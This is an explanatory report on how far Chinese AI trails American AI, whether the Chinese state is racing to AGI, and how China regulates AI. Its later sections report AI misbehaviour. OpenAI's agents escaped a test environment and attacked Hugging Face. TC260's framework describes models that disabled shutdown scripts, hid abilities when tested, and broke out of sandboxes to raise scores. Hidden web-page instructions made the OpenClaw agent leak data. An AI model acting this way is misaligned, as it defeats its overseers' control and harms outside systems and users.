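| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models from any country | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
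| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, all subjects | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking only | June 2026 | About 4 months |

Epoch's estimates use its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and measures the lag from the last day when the best American score was no higher, ignoring differences of less than a point. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. In December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the lag was about eight months.

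CAISI compares models using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had an even chance of answering a question correctly, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

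CAISI estimated the lag from these scores by finding the American model closest in ability to each Chinese one. V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, which is about eight months older, and GLM-5.2 was closest to GPT-5.2, which is from December 2025 and about six months older. China may have gained less than the change from eight months to six suggests, because the two evaluations covered different subjects. In May, abstract reasoning was one of five equally weighted subjects, and V4 Pro scored 46% on it while GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The July results include no test of abstract reasoning.

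CAISI also measures the lag around a Chinese model's release, when the lag is smallest. Epoch averages the lag over every day, including the months when Chinese developers release nothing new and American developers pull further ahead. An eight-month lag at release therefore means China is further behind than an eight-month average would.

A later test was much less favourable to Chinese AI, so the July figure for hacking should not be read as a general result. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, while top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any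 of the 41 tasks, whereas leading American models did in 20.

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Writers often quote Epoch's figure of four months as China's lag, but it measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The two lags are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. They would differ if Chinese companies kept their best models closed, or if an American company released its best model openly, which would shrink the open-weight lag without any progress in China. Alibaba already offers some models only through its own service, but in Epoch's data one of these, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 149.1 in spring 2026, below the 151.6 of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6.

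The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag would be six months. A rough calculation from the scores gives about seven months, which is close to the estimates for China. The average gap was 8 points, and a later Epoch analysis found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

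### Why benchmark scores give different answers

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, the comparison uses a benchmark called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that this was the smallest gap on record.

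Seven weeks later, in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported the opposite. It compared the leading models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower. New American models account for part of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also revised its index, adding benchmarks on which Chinese models did worse.

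Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the tests are. On one mathematics competition in CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. The top six models on LiveBench were within about 2.3 points of one another, so a small gap there may mean that the test no longer separates strong models well. SPAR (2026), a project from a mentoring programme for AI safety research, compared 447 models and found that the measured gap between the two countries varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

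Another problem with rankings is that they change with every release, so a model can fall without getting any worse. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Developers can also choose tests that suit their models, or train with those tests in mind. V4 Pro was about level with American models two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are not public. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. The difference could come from tuning for public benchmarks, or from an honest choice of tests that happened to suit the model, since CAISI's private tests cover different skills.

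American developers also report scores that favor their models. SPAR compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent scores for the same model and test, and found that the developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. However, Epoch AI thinks that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public ones. If that's right, public scores make the Chinese lag look shorter than it is.

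### Chips and training compute

China is much further behind in computing than its models' scores suggest. Epoch estimates that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Qwen3-Max, and that Elon Musk's company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶, or 33 times as many, to train Grok 4. Yet Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on Epoch's index. Epoch calls both compute estimates speculative, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if they were far off. Epoch is more confident in its estimate for DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with about a fifth of the computing that Epoch estimates for GPT-4 and scored 13 points higher.

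Developers learn to get more from each calculation, so a follower can match the leader's earlier models with much less computing than the leader used. This helps China stay only a few months behind, but it does not show that China could take the lead with so much less computing. These estimates also leave out the experiments before the final training run, in which a company with more chips can try more ideas.

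China's chip supply is hard to count because Chinese companies do much of their training abroad. Graylin attended China's main AI conference in July and writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that practitioners there put Huawei's AI chips roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese developers therefore still relied largely on advanced Nvidia hardware in other countries to train their best models. Counting only the chips inside China would underestimate what its developers could use.

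American export controls, which are meant to slow China's progress, have since made this harder. By November the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its next models as a result. The Tom's Hardware article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, and cites an Epoch estimate that puts the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months.

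### Copied and hidden abilities

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to The Korea Times, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract abilities from advanced American models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on it.

If the American agencies are right, the lag partly measures how quickly Chinese developers can copy. It would then be a poor guide to how well they would do without copying, or to whether they could ever take the lead, since a developer that only copies would have nothing left to copy once it caught up. The lag would also depend on how well American companies protect their models. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, but the rules on renting chips tightened at around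 the same time. If Chinese models do fall further behind, researchers will struggle to tell whether the defences or the chip rules were responsible, and therefore how much copying matters.

How a model got its abilities matters little to someone worried about misuse. Remler therefore argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, because a policy based on rankings encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. This is good advice about misuse, but anyone who wants to know how much time the United States has to spare still needs to know how far behind China is. Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, published a translation of Remler's report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which gives the report's estimate of the lag as 3 to 12 months. The site's editors introduce the report as a product of confrontational thinking that serves the case for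 suppressing China, and ask readers to treat it critically.

Estimates of the lag can miss models that nobody outside a company can test. American companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, which Epoch thinks may make the real lag longer than its estimate. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, though the heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close theirs. Such limits would leave foreign researchers testing China's second-best models, and they would probably overestimate the lag.

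### How well did earlier forecasts do?

Few people who predicted the gap said how they would measure it or gave a date, so any verdict on their predictions is rough. Ding's view of hardware has held up. In 2018 China's chip production met less than 13% of its demand, and he wrote that catching up might take a long time, if it happened at all. Lu's expectation that data would put China ahead has held up poorly, as have the claims of an imminent Chinese lead that Ding criticised in 2019. But DeepSeek would also have surprised anyone who took Ding's index to mean that Chinese models would be half as good as American ones.

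DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and stock markets around the world fell as investors realised that a Chinese company could compete with the leading American ones at lower cost. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 (136.6) and o1 from December 2024 (142.7), which put it one to four months behind OpenAI. This lag was unusually short for China, and many people concluded that the gap was closing for good. In May Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that had heard Ding in 2019, said that China was doing better than Americans thought and that he assumed "that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025).

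The gap then widened again. The best Chinese score on Epoch's index stayed at about 145 from July to December 2025, while the best American score rose from 147 in April to 154 in November. No hidden Chinese leader has appeared either. A company with the world's best model in May 2025 would have had strong commercial reasons to release it, yet a year later the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still 8 points behind. R1 was good evidence that Chinese developers could follow American ones closely with far less computing, but weak evidence that they were about to overtake them.

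Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI as Ding once did, finds the same mistake in Washington in late 2026. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she observes that evaluations have put Chinese models behind for the past year, while commentators have continually described China as catching up. She blames a habit of mistaking ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. There is also a more innocent explanation. If both countries improve at the same pace, the lag stays the same, but a Chinese company still matches an American model that had recently seemed remarkable every few months, and each time it looks like news.

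## Is the Chinese state trying to build artificial general intelligence first?

People who say that China is racing to AGI may mean that Chinese companies want to build it, that the Chinese state wants to lead the world in AI, or that the state is running or funding a race to build AGI before the United States does. Each claim needs different evidence. A founder's statements, the models a company trains and the people it hires can show that the company wants AGI. Official plans, targets and budgets can show that the state wants to lead in AI. Evidence of a state race would be an official goal that names AGI and treats coming first as important, along with money, chips and researchers concentrated on the developers most likely to succeed. The public evidence is good for the companies' ambitions and the state's wish to lead, but much weaker for a state race to AGI.

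At least two leading Chinese developers openly want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create it, as Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's collection *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest case that the state is pursuing AGI. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), who said in September 2025 that AGI is "a certainty" and that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence.

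Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI as a turning point in history than the American industry does. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin found that Chinese developers define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. That definition is close to common American ones, so the difference is mostly in what people expect to happen once AGI exists. Someone who expects it to bring ordinary economic benefits has less reason to insist on building it first than someone who expects it to bring lasting dominance.

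The companies' ambitions are also poor evidence of what the state wants, because their investment in AI began well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich observed in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

### What the official texts contain

| Text | General intelligence | Economic use | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, July 2017 | One disputed phrase in a list of research topics | Targets for the size of the AI industry | Admits gaps in high-end chips, algorithms and equipment |
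| Xi Jinping to the Politburo, April 2025 | Not named | Integration of AI with industry | "Autonomous and controllable" hardware and software |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Not among the targets | The main purpose | Chips, software and data as foundations |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | "Explore development paths" towards it | AI Plus across the economy | Breakthroughs in "key core technologies" |
| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Not among his four proposals | AI as an engine of growth | Little, since the theme was openness |

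The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called for China to keep pace with the world's most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, and for related industries to grow from 1 trillion to 5 trillion and then 10 trillion yuan over the same period. The State Council plainly wanted China to lead, but its targets were for rank and industry size, and none required a particular level of machine intelligence.

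China may have met the 2030 target for the core industry about five years early. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports that China's AI-related industries were worth more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025, though the categories may not match those of 2017. In March 2026 the head of China's economic planning agency projected AI-related output of more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure the State Council set in 2017 as its target for related industries.

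The dispute over AGI in the 2017 plan is about how to translate one phrase, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Jamestown translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and concludes that general intelligence has been a goal since 2017. DigiChina's translators wrote "data-driven common AI data models and theories". They seem to have mistaken 数学 (mathematics) for 数据 (data), but "common" is defensible because the grammar does not show whether 通用 (general or common) describes the AI or the models.

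Another passage in the plan gives Jamestown better support. In it, the State Council said it wanted systems that combine people and machines to "approach or exceed human intelligence levels" in learning and thinking. However, the plan also covers quantum computing, virtual reality and driverless ships, so it reads more like a list of everything promising in AI than a strategy focused on one outcome.

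Xi's own statements before 2026 were about competition and self-reliance. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition. Jamestown acknowledges that he did not use the term AGI. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he spoke to the Politburo about AI again, which Jamestown treats as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. Its main evidence is the phrase 占领先机、赢得优势, which it translates in one place as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and in another as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to the word "decisive", which makes Xi sound as if he were calling for a race to a finish line.

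The State Council issued its AI Plus policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, in August 2025. Its stated purpose, in the opening lines translated in Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy*, is the "broad and deep integration" of AI with the economy and society. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the State Council wants the penetration rate of intelligent devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it wants China to have an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

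Jamestown calls these targets "AGI-linked", but none of the phrases it quotes from the policy contains the Chinese term for AGI. Jamestown also counts the industry ministry's plans for "general large models" as part of the pursuit of AGI. A related manufacturing policy, translated by CSET, aims for the "deep application of three to five general purpose large models" in industry. Factories can only apply models that exist, so "general" here probably means models like those behind today's chatbots.

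### Half a sentence in the five-year plan

In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The consultancy Trivium China called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from AI Safety in China, notes one brief earlier mention, at a Politburo session in 2023.

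The new plan calls for encouraging several kinds of AI and says to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Costigan prefers to translate the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, as "general-purpose AI" because she thinks it refers to the range of uses, not to humanlike intelligence. Concordia AI considers both translations possible and warns that the term may not have the connotations that "AGI" has in English.

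The rest of the plan suggests that the phrase means something beyond current technology. The plan covers general-purpose large models separately, and China already has those, so the government would not need to explore paths to them. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence also uses the term in its name, and its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. "AGI" is therefore a reasonable translation, as long as readers don't assume that Chinese planners expect it soon or expect it to transform the balance of power.

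Even on that reading, the plan is weak evidence of a race, because exploring paths doesn't commit anyone to a date or a method. The LessWrong post argues that half a sentence in a 140-page document is very little for such an important invention, and infers that the planners don't understand what AGI would mean. They may just as easily understand the idea and doubt that AGI is close. The government's annual work report, published at the same time, did not mention AGI.

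One commenter on the same post argues that a five-year plan matters more than the 2017 plan because it usually affects which provincial leaders are promoted, and so directs state resources. This is a good reason to take the five-year plan seriously, but the promotion incentive mostly favours adopting AI. Graylin writes that regional leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. An official can improve most of those results within one term by attracting robot makers, whereas a laboratory that might produce AGI in ten years would help mainly with innovation.

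The plan is much more definite about self-reliance. Paul Triolo, who helped translate the 2017 plan, writes in the DigiChina collection that the new plan puts unprecedented emphasis on ending China's dependence on foreign technology, and that its predecessor predates the main American chip controls. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. Concordia AI counts 30, presumably by a different rule, but the increase is large on either count.

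Four months later, Xi gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He proposed openness, security and human control, respect for different cultures, and cooperation through the United Nations. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Kristy Loke, a MATS fellow who studies Chinese AI governance, writes in Graylin and colleagues that this vision implicitly rejects an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive. But Xi was speaking to foreign guests at the launch of a new international organisation based in Shanghai, so he had good reason to talk about openness whatever his government's private aims. His remarks to the Politburo are better evidence of those aims, and they were more competitive.

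### Research at the frontier and diffusion through the economy

In CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, William Hannas and his colleagues write that the United States and China are racing to build AGI, and that DeepSeek shares this aim with other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. They also think that building ever larger models may not be the only route to AGI, or even the best one. Chinese researchers have long worked on alternatives, including brain-inspired AI, which borrows from the way brains store information and learn. The 2017 plan covers brain-inspired chips and systems with common-sense reasoning.

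If Hannas is right about the routes, analysts who only compare language models and count chips could miss an important Chinese effort. The warning is useful, but it makes the claim harder to test, since a lack of large training runs would no longer count against it. So far the Chinese models closest to the American frontier have been large language models, built in much the same way as their American rivals.

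Local programmes are the best documentary evidence of state interest in AGI, because many of them mention AGI by name. Beijing's city government and the science and education ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu. Zhu is a computer vision specialist who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city government announced measures to pool computing power, create open training data and explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. In April 2025 Shanghai listed embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of its AGI programme.

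Other local programmes used the same term for more ordinary projects. In 2023, Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for *applications* of general AI. More than 120 companies entered Inner Mongolia's and more than 300 teams entered Anhui's. Some winners could get large subsidies if they moved to Anhui, so the province was probably after jobs and tax revenue. These programmes show that Chinese officials like the term and that some public money goes to serious AGI research, but not that Beijing is coordinating a race.

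Analysts who think China puts diffusion first, the spread of AI through the economy, rely largely on the same official texts. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, and calls the story of a race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". Costigan thinks the government has set limits on the discussion, so that companies may talk about AGI but know that officials don't want it to become the country's only approach to AI. She points out that AGI is in the five-year plan but was not pressing enough for the one-year plan.

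Jamestown reasonably replies that Beijing sees frontier research and diffusion as mutually reinforcing. Sales of useful AI can pay for research, and better models are easier to sell. Evidence that China cares about adoption therefore does not show that it is indifferent to AGI. Chorzempa also finds more rivalry in the five-year plan than the contrast with America suggests. He quotes its language about "fierce international competition" and winning the "strategic initiative", and thinks its tone is strikingly similar to that of the American government's AI plan.

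This makes a simple choice between "racing" and "diffusing" unhelpful. A government can want both and can easily put both in a plan. Its priorities become clearer when it has to divide scarce resources between them.

### Where the money and the chips go

China spends heavily on AI, but far less than the United States. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Bank of America projected 600 to 700 billion yuan, or roughly $85 to $100 billion, for the whole of China in 2025. The ratio of about seven to one is only a rough guide, because the years differ and the Bank of America projection comes second-hand from Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*. Older figures are also a reason for caution. In 2020, CSET estimated that China's public spending on AI research had been a few billion dollars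 in 2018, when many people were quoting tens of billions.

Bank of America expected the government to provide up to 400 billion yuan, more than half of the total. That money would not necessarily go towards AGI, since a data centre can serve a tax office as well as an AI laboratory. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often with no regard for demand. State companies and agencies also kept their own small installations instead of renting from large cloud providers, and all of these now compete for the same limited supply of AI chips. Central planners want to regain control over what gets built. If the state had been trying to reach AGI first, it would probably have concentrated its chips much earlier.

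Chinese subsidies also favor self-reliance over speed. Charles Sun of Yale describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres with Chinese chips. Developers who want public contracts in effect have to make their models run on those chips, and Graylin reports that this takes up engineering time they could have spent on better models. This policy makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition and fears that Washington will cut off its supplies than for one that thinks AGI is two years away and that the first to build it will win. A government expecting a long competition could still be trying to build AGI first, so the subsidies are evidence only that China isn't rushing to do so.

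The distribution of the newest domestic hardware fits the same pattern. At the Shanghai conference, Triolo saw Huawei's Atlas 950, a system that links up to 8,192 AI chips. He expects its first users to be mainly Huawei itself, state-backed cloud providers, telecommunications companies and other state-owned enterprises, rather than the independent developers with the best models.

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that the Chinese state is funding a race to AGI. Graylin reports that the company is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and owes its valuation partly to an expectation that the state will support it. It is moving towards models that handle images and sound as well as text, which it considers necessary for AGI. The state therefore owns part of a company that is trying to build AGI, but its reason for buying the stake is less clear. Central and local governments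 are seeking shares in many start-ups, and a world-famous national champion would appeal even to a government with no interest in AGI.

### After the American models and incidents of 2026

In 2026, American companies released much more capable models, including Anthropic's Mythos. That year, OpenAI's agents also escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Either development could have changed Chinese leaders' minds by making AGI seem closer or more dangerous.

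Triolo and Graylin attended the same conference that July and formed different impressions. Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" about safety since 2025 and called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as security and control of information, and he found that developers largely did not prioritize loss of control. Both accounts can be right, because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes and Graylin was describing regulators and companies.

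Xi's speech is weak evidence that the incidents changed anything. He spoke on 17 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to its own report. His wording was not new either. The State Council asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2017, and in March 2026 the industry minister said that AI must remain under people's control.

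Later signs are a little stronger. In September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. By late October it had also reported that China had introduced export controls on AI, though AI Safety in China said they were unlikely to end the release of open-weight models. The controls suggest that officials increasingly treat advanced models as strategic assets. That supports the claim that the state wants to lead in AI, but a government could adopt the same controls for ordinary commercial or security reasons. No Chinese leader seems to have said publicly that the American models changed the country's goals.

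Much of this is impossible to settle from outside China. Foreigners can read only published summaries of Politburo meetings, and they don't know what DeepSeek's state shareholders have asked of it. Military work is even harder to observe. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan prioritises the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned systems, but outsiders can infer little from this about any military interest in general intelligence. Hannas and his colleagues concluded from DeepSeek's sudden rise that the United States and its allies had no reliable way to track China's progress.

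A secret national project to build AGI would be harder to hide than an intention to start one, because it would need many advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and many of China's best researchers. But intentions can change quickly. The Chinese government already owns part of DeepSeek, and Triolo expects it to help decide who gets the output of China's most advanced chip factories. If China's leaders came to believe that AGI was close and that coming first mattered, they could build on this influence.

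## How does China regulate AI, and do the rules cover catastrophic risk?

China's binding AI rules mostly cover services that companies offer to the public. Officials and standards committees also write about catastrophic risk, including loss of control, but so far mainly in documents that carry no penalties. By late 2026, officials were drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), and two ministries had proposed export controls on China's most advanced models.

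### How a rule is made

Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan compares Chinese rule-making to a funnel. The process starts with a public problem, such as delivery apps' algorithms pushing riders to take risks on the road. The Communist Party's ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities limit the acceptable responses. Scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks such as CAICT then argue about what to do, and the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries settle on a text. Ideas can skip a stage or return to an earlier one. Companies influence even the vocabulary. Tencent had promoted "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media, as a neutral alternative to "deepfake".

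The rules on agents followed a similar route in 2026. OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a user's computer, was spreading quickly in China, and in February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions were risky. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's mascot. AI Safety in China reports that TC260 had drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely by early April. In May the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. This national policy came about three months after the first warning, though TC260 had been working on agent standards before OpenClaw became popular.

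The Cyberspace Administration usually publishes a draft for comment before finalizing a rule. In December 2025 it published one on human-like AI services, such as AI companions. The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation in an emergency, for example if a user talked about suicide. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the final version of April 2026 requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. It also covers fewer services, but it protects children more strictly, with a complete ban on virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. The final version spares companies the expense of providing human takeovers for millions of users, so anyone who wants China to require expensive tests of frontier models should expect similar resistance.

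In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a longer cycle in which policy moves between control and growth as China's leaders revise their view of the country's technology and economy. If Singer and Sheehan are right, leaders who think China is falling behind will be less willing to impose strict safety rules, even if the danger is growing.

### The binding rules

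China has no general AI law. Its binding rules mostly cover one kind of service or activity at a time.

| Rule | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | File details of the algorithm; let users turn off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media | In force January 2023 | Label altered or generated media; check users' identities |
| Generative AI | In force August 2023 | Use lawful training data; respect "core socialist values"; pass a security assessment before a public launch |
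| Labelling | In force September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's hidden data |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | A new clause on AI, but no new duty |
| AI ethics review | Issued April 2026 | Set up ethics committees that review projects before they proceed |
| Human-like services | In force July 2026 | Intervene when users are in danger; offer no virtual partners to minors |

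AI Safety in China concluded that the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law showed continued political attention to AI but added no legal requirement. Another amendment matters more for security. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* explains that the law used to cover foreign activity only if it harmed critical infrastructure, but now covers any foreign conduct that endangers China's networks.

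The generative AI rules exempt companies and laboratories that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without going through the security assessment.

The ethics measures come closer to covering that case, because a committee has to review a project before it starts. But the committee usually belongs to the institution proposing the project, and only certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. Much will depend on the supporting standards, which CAICT plans to help write. CAICT may also open a centre that carries out the reviews.

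### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

A Chinese company that has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public first has to assess it against a national standard for generative AI security, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge applications, so the company has little choice.

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 risks and every language and type of content the chatbot offers. It must update them at least once a month, as China Media Project explains. The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medicine. None covers loss of control or help with biological weapons. AI Safety in China likewise found that the final versions of China's first national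 standards on AI security focused on current harms.

Under TC260's 2024 version of the standard, a tester puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the chatbot, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. The chatbot also has to refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a list of permitted ones. The permitted questions include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

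The start-up then sends its assessment to the Cyberspace Administration's Shanghai office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. Local officials try out the chatbot and pass the application to the national office, which decides. If the company gets a filing number, it can launch. A business that only builds an app on somebody else's approved model follows a simpler registration process with the local office.

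One set of sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped to draft the standard, classes efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. For a 2025 China Media Project article, Alex Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's recommended none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's recommended some but also praised the government. When he asked Zhipu's chatbot about Taiwan's democratisation, it replied that there was no such process. The test was small, but it suggests that Chinese developers change their models considerably to satisfy the regulator.

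### Three versions of a safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework contains the clearest official descriptions of extreme risk. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. The framework is not binding. A foreign ministry spokesman described the latest version as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

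| Version | Loss of control | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons, and to cyberattacks |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same danger could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; a new principle calls for "preventing loss of control" | Extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
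| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have already resisted shutdown, deceived testers or broken out of test environments | Agents could start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task |

In the first version, TC260 wrote only that such a future "could not be ruled out", as paraphrased in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Carnegie Endowment found that the second version discussed catastrophic risks in greater depth, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, though praise is to be expected because he was writing on the regulator's own website.

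TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives examples of loss of control, which earlier versions had only predicted. It describes models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts so they could keep working, and models that hid their abilities when they detected a test. It also describes models that escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores, which closely matches the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed human control.

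TC260 discusses cyberattacks at length. It expects agents to let people without technical skills launch complex attacks using ordinary language, and it thinks that defences based on fixed rules may stop working. It also recognises that users can remove the safety features from open-weight models, and that the developer can't repair every copy. With closed models, outsiders can't easily check the developer's safety rules.

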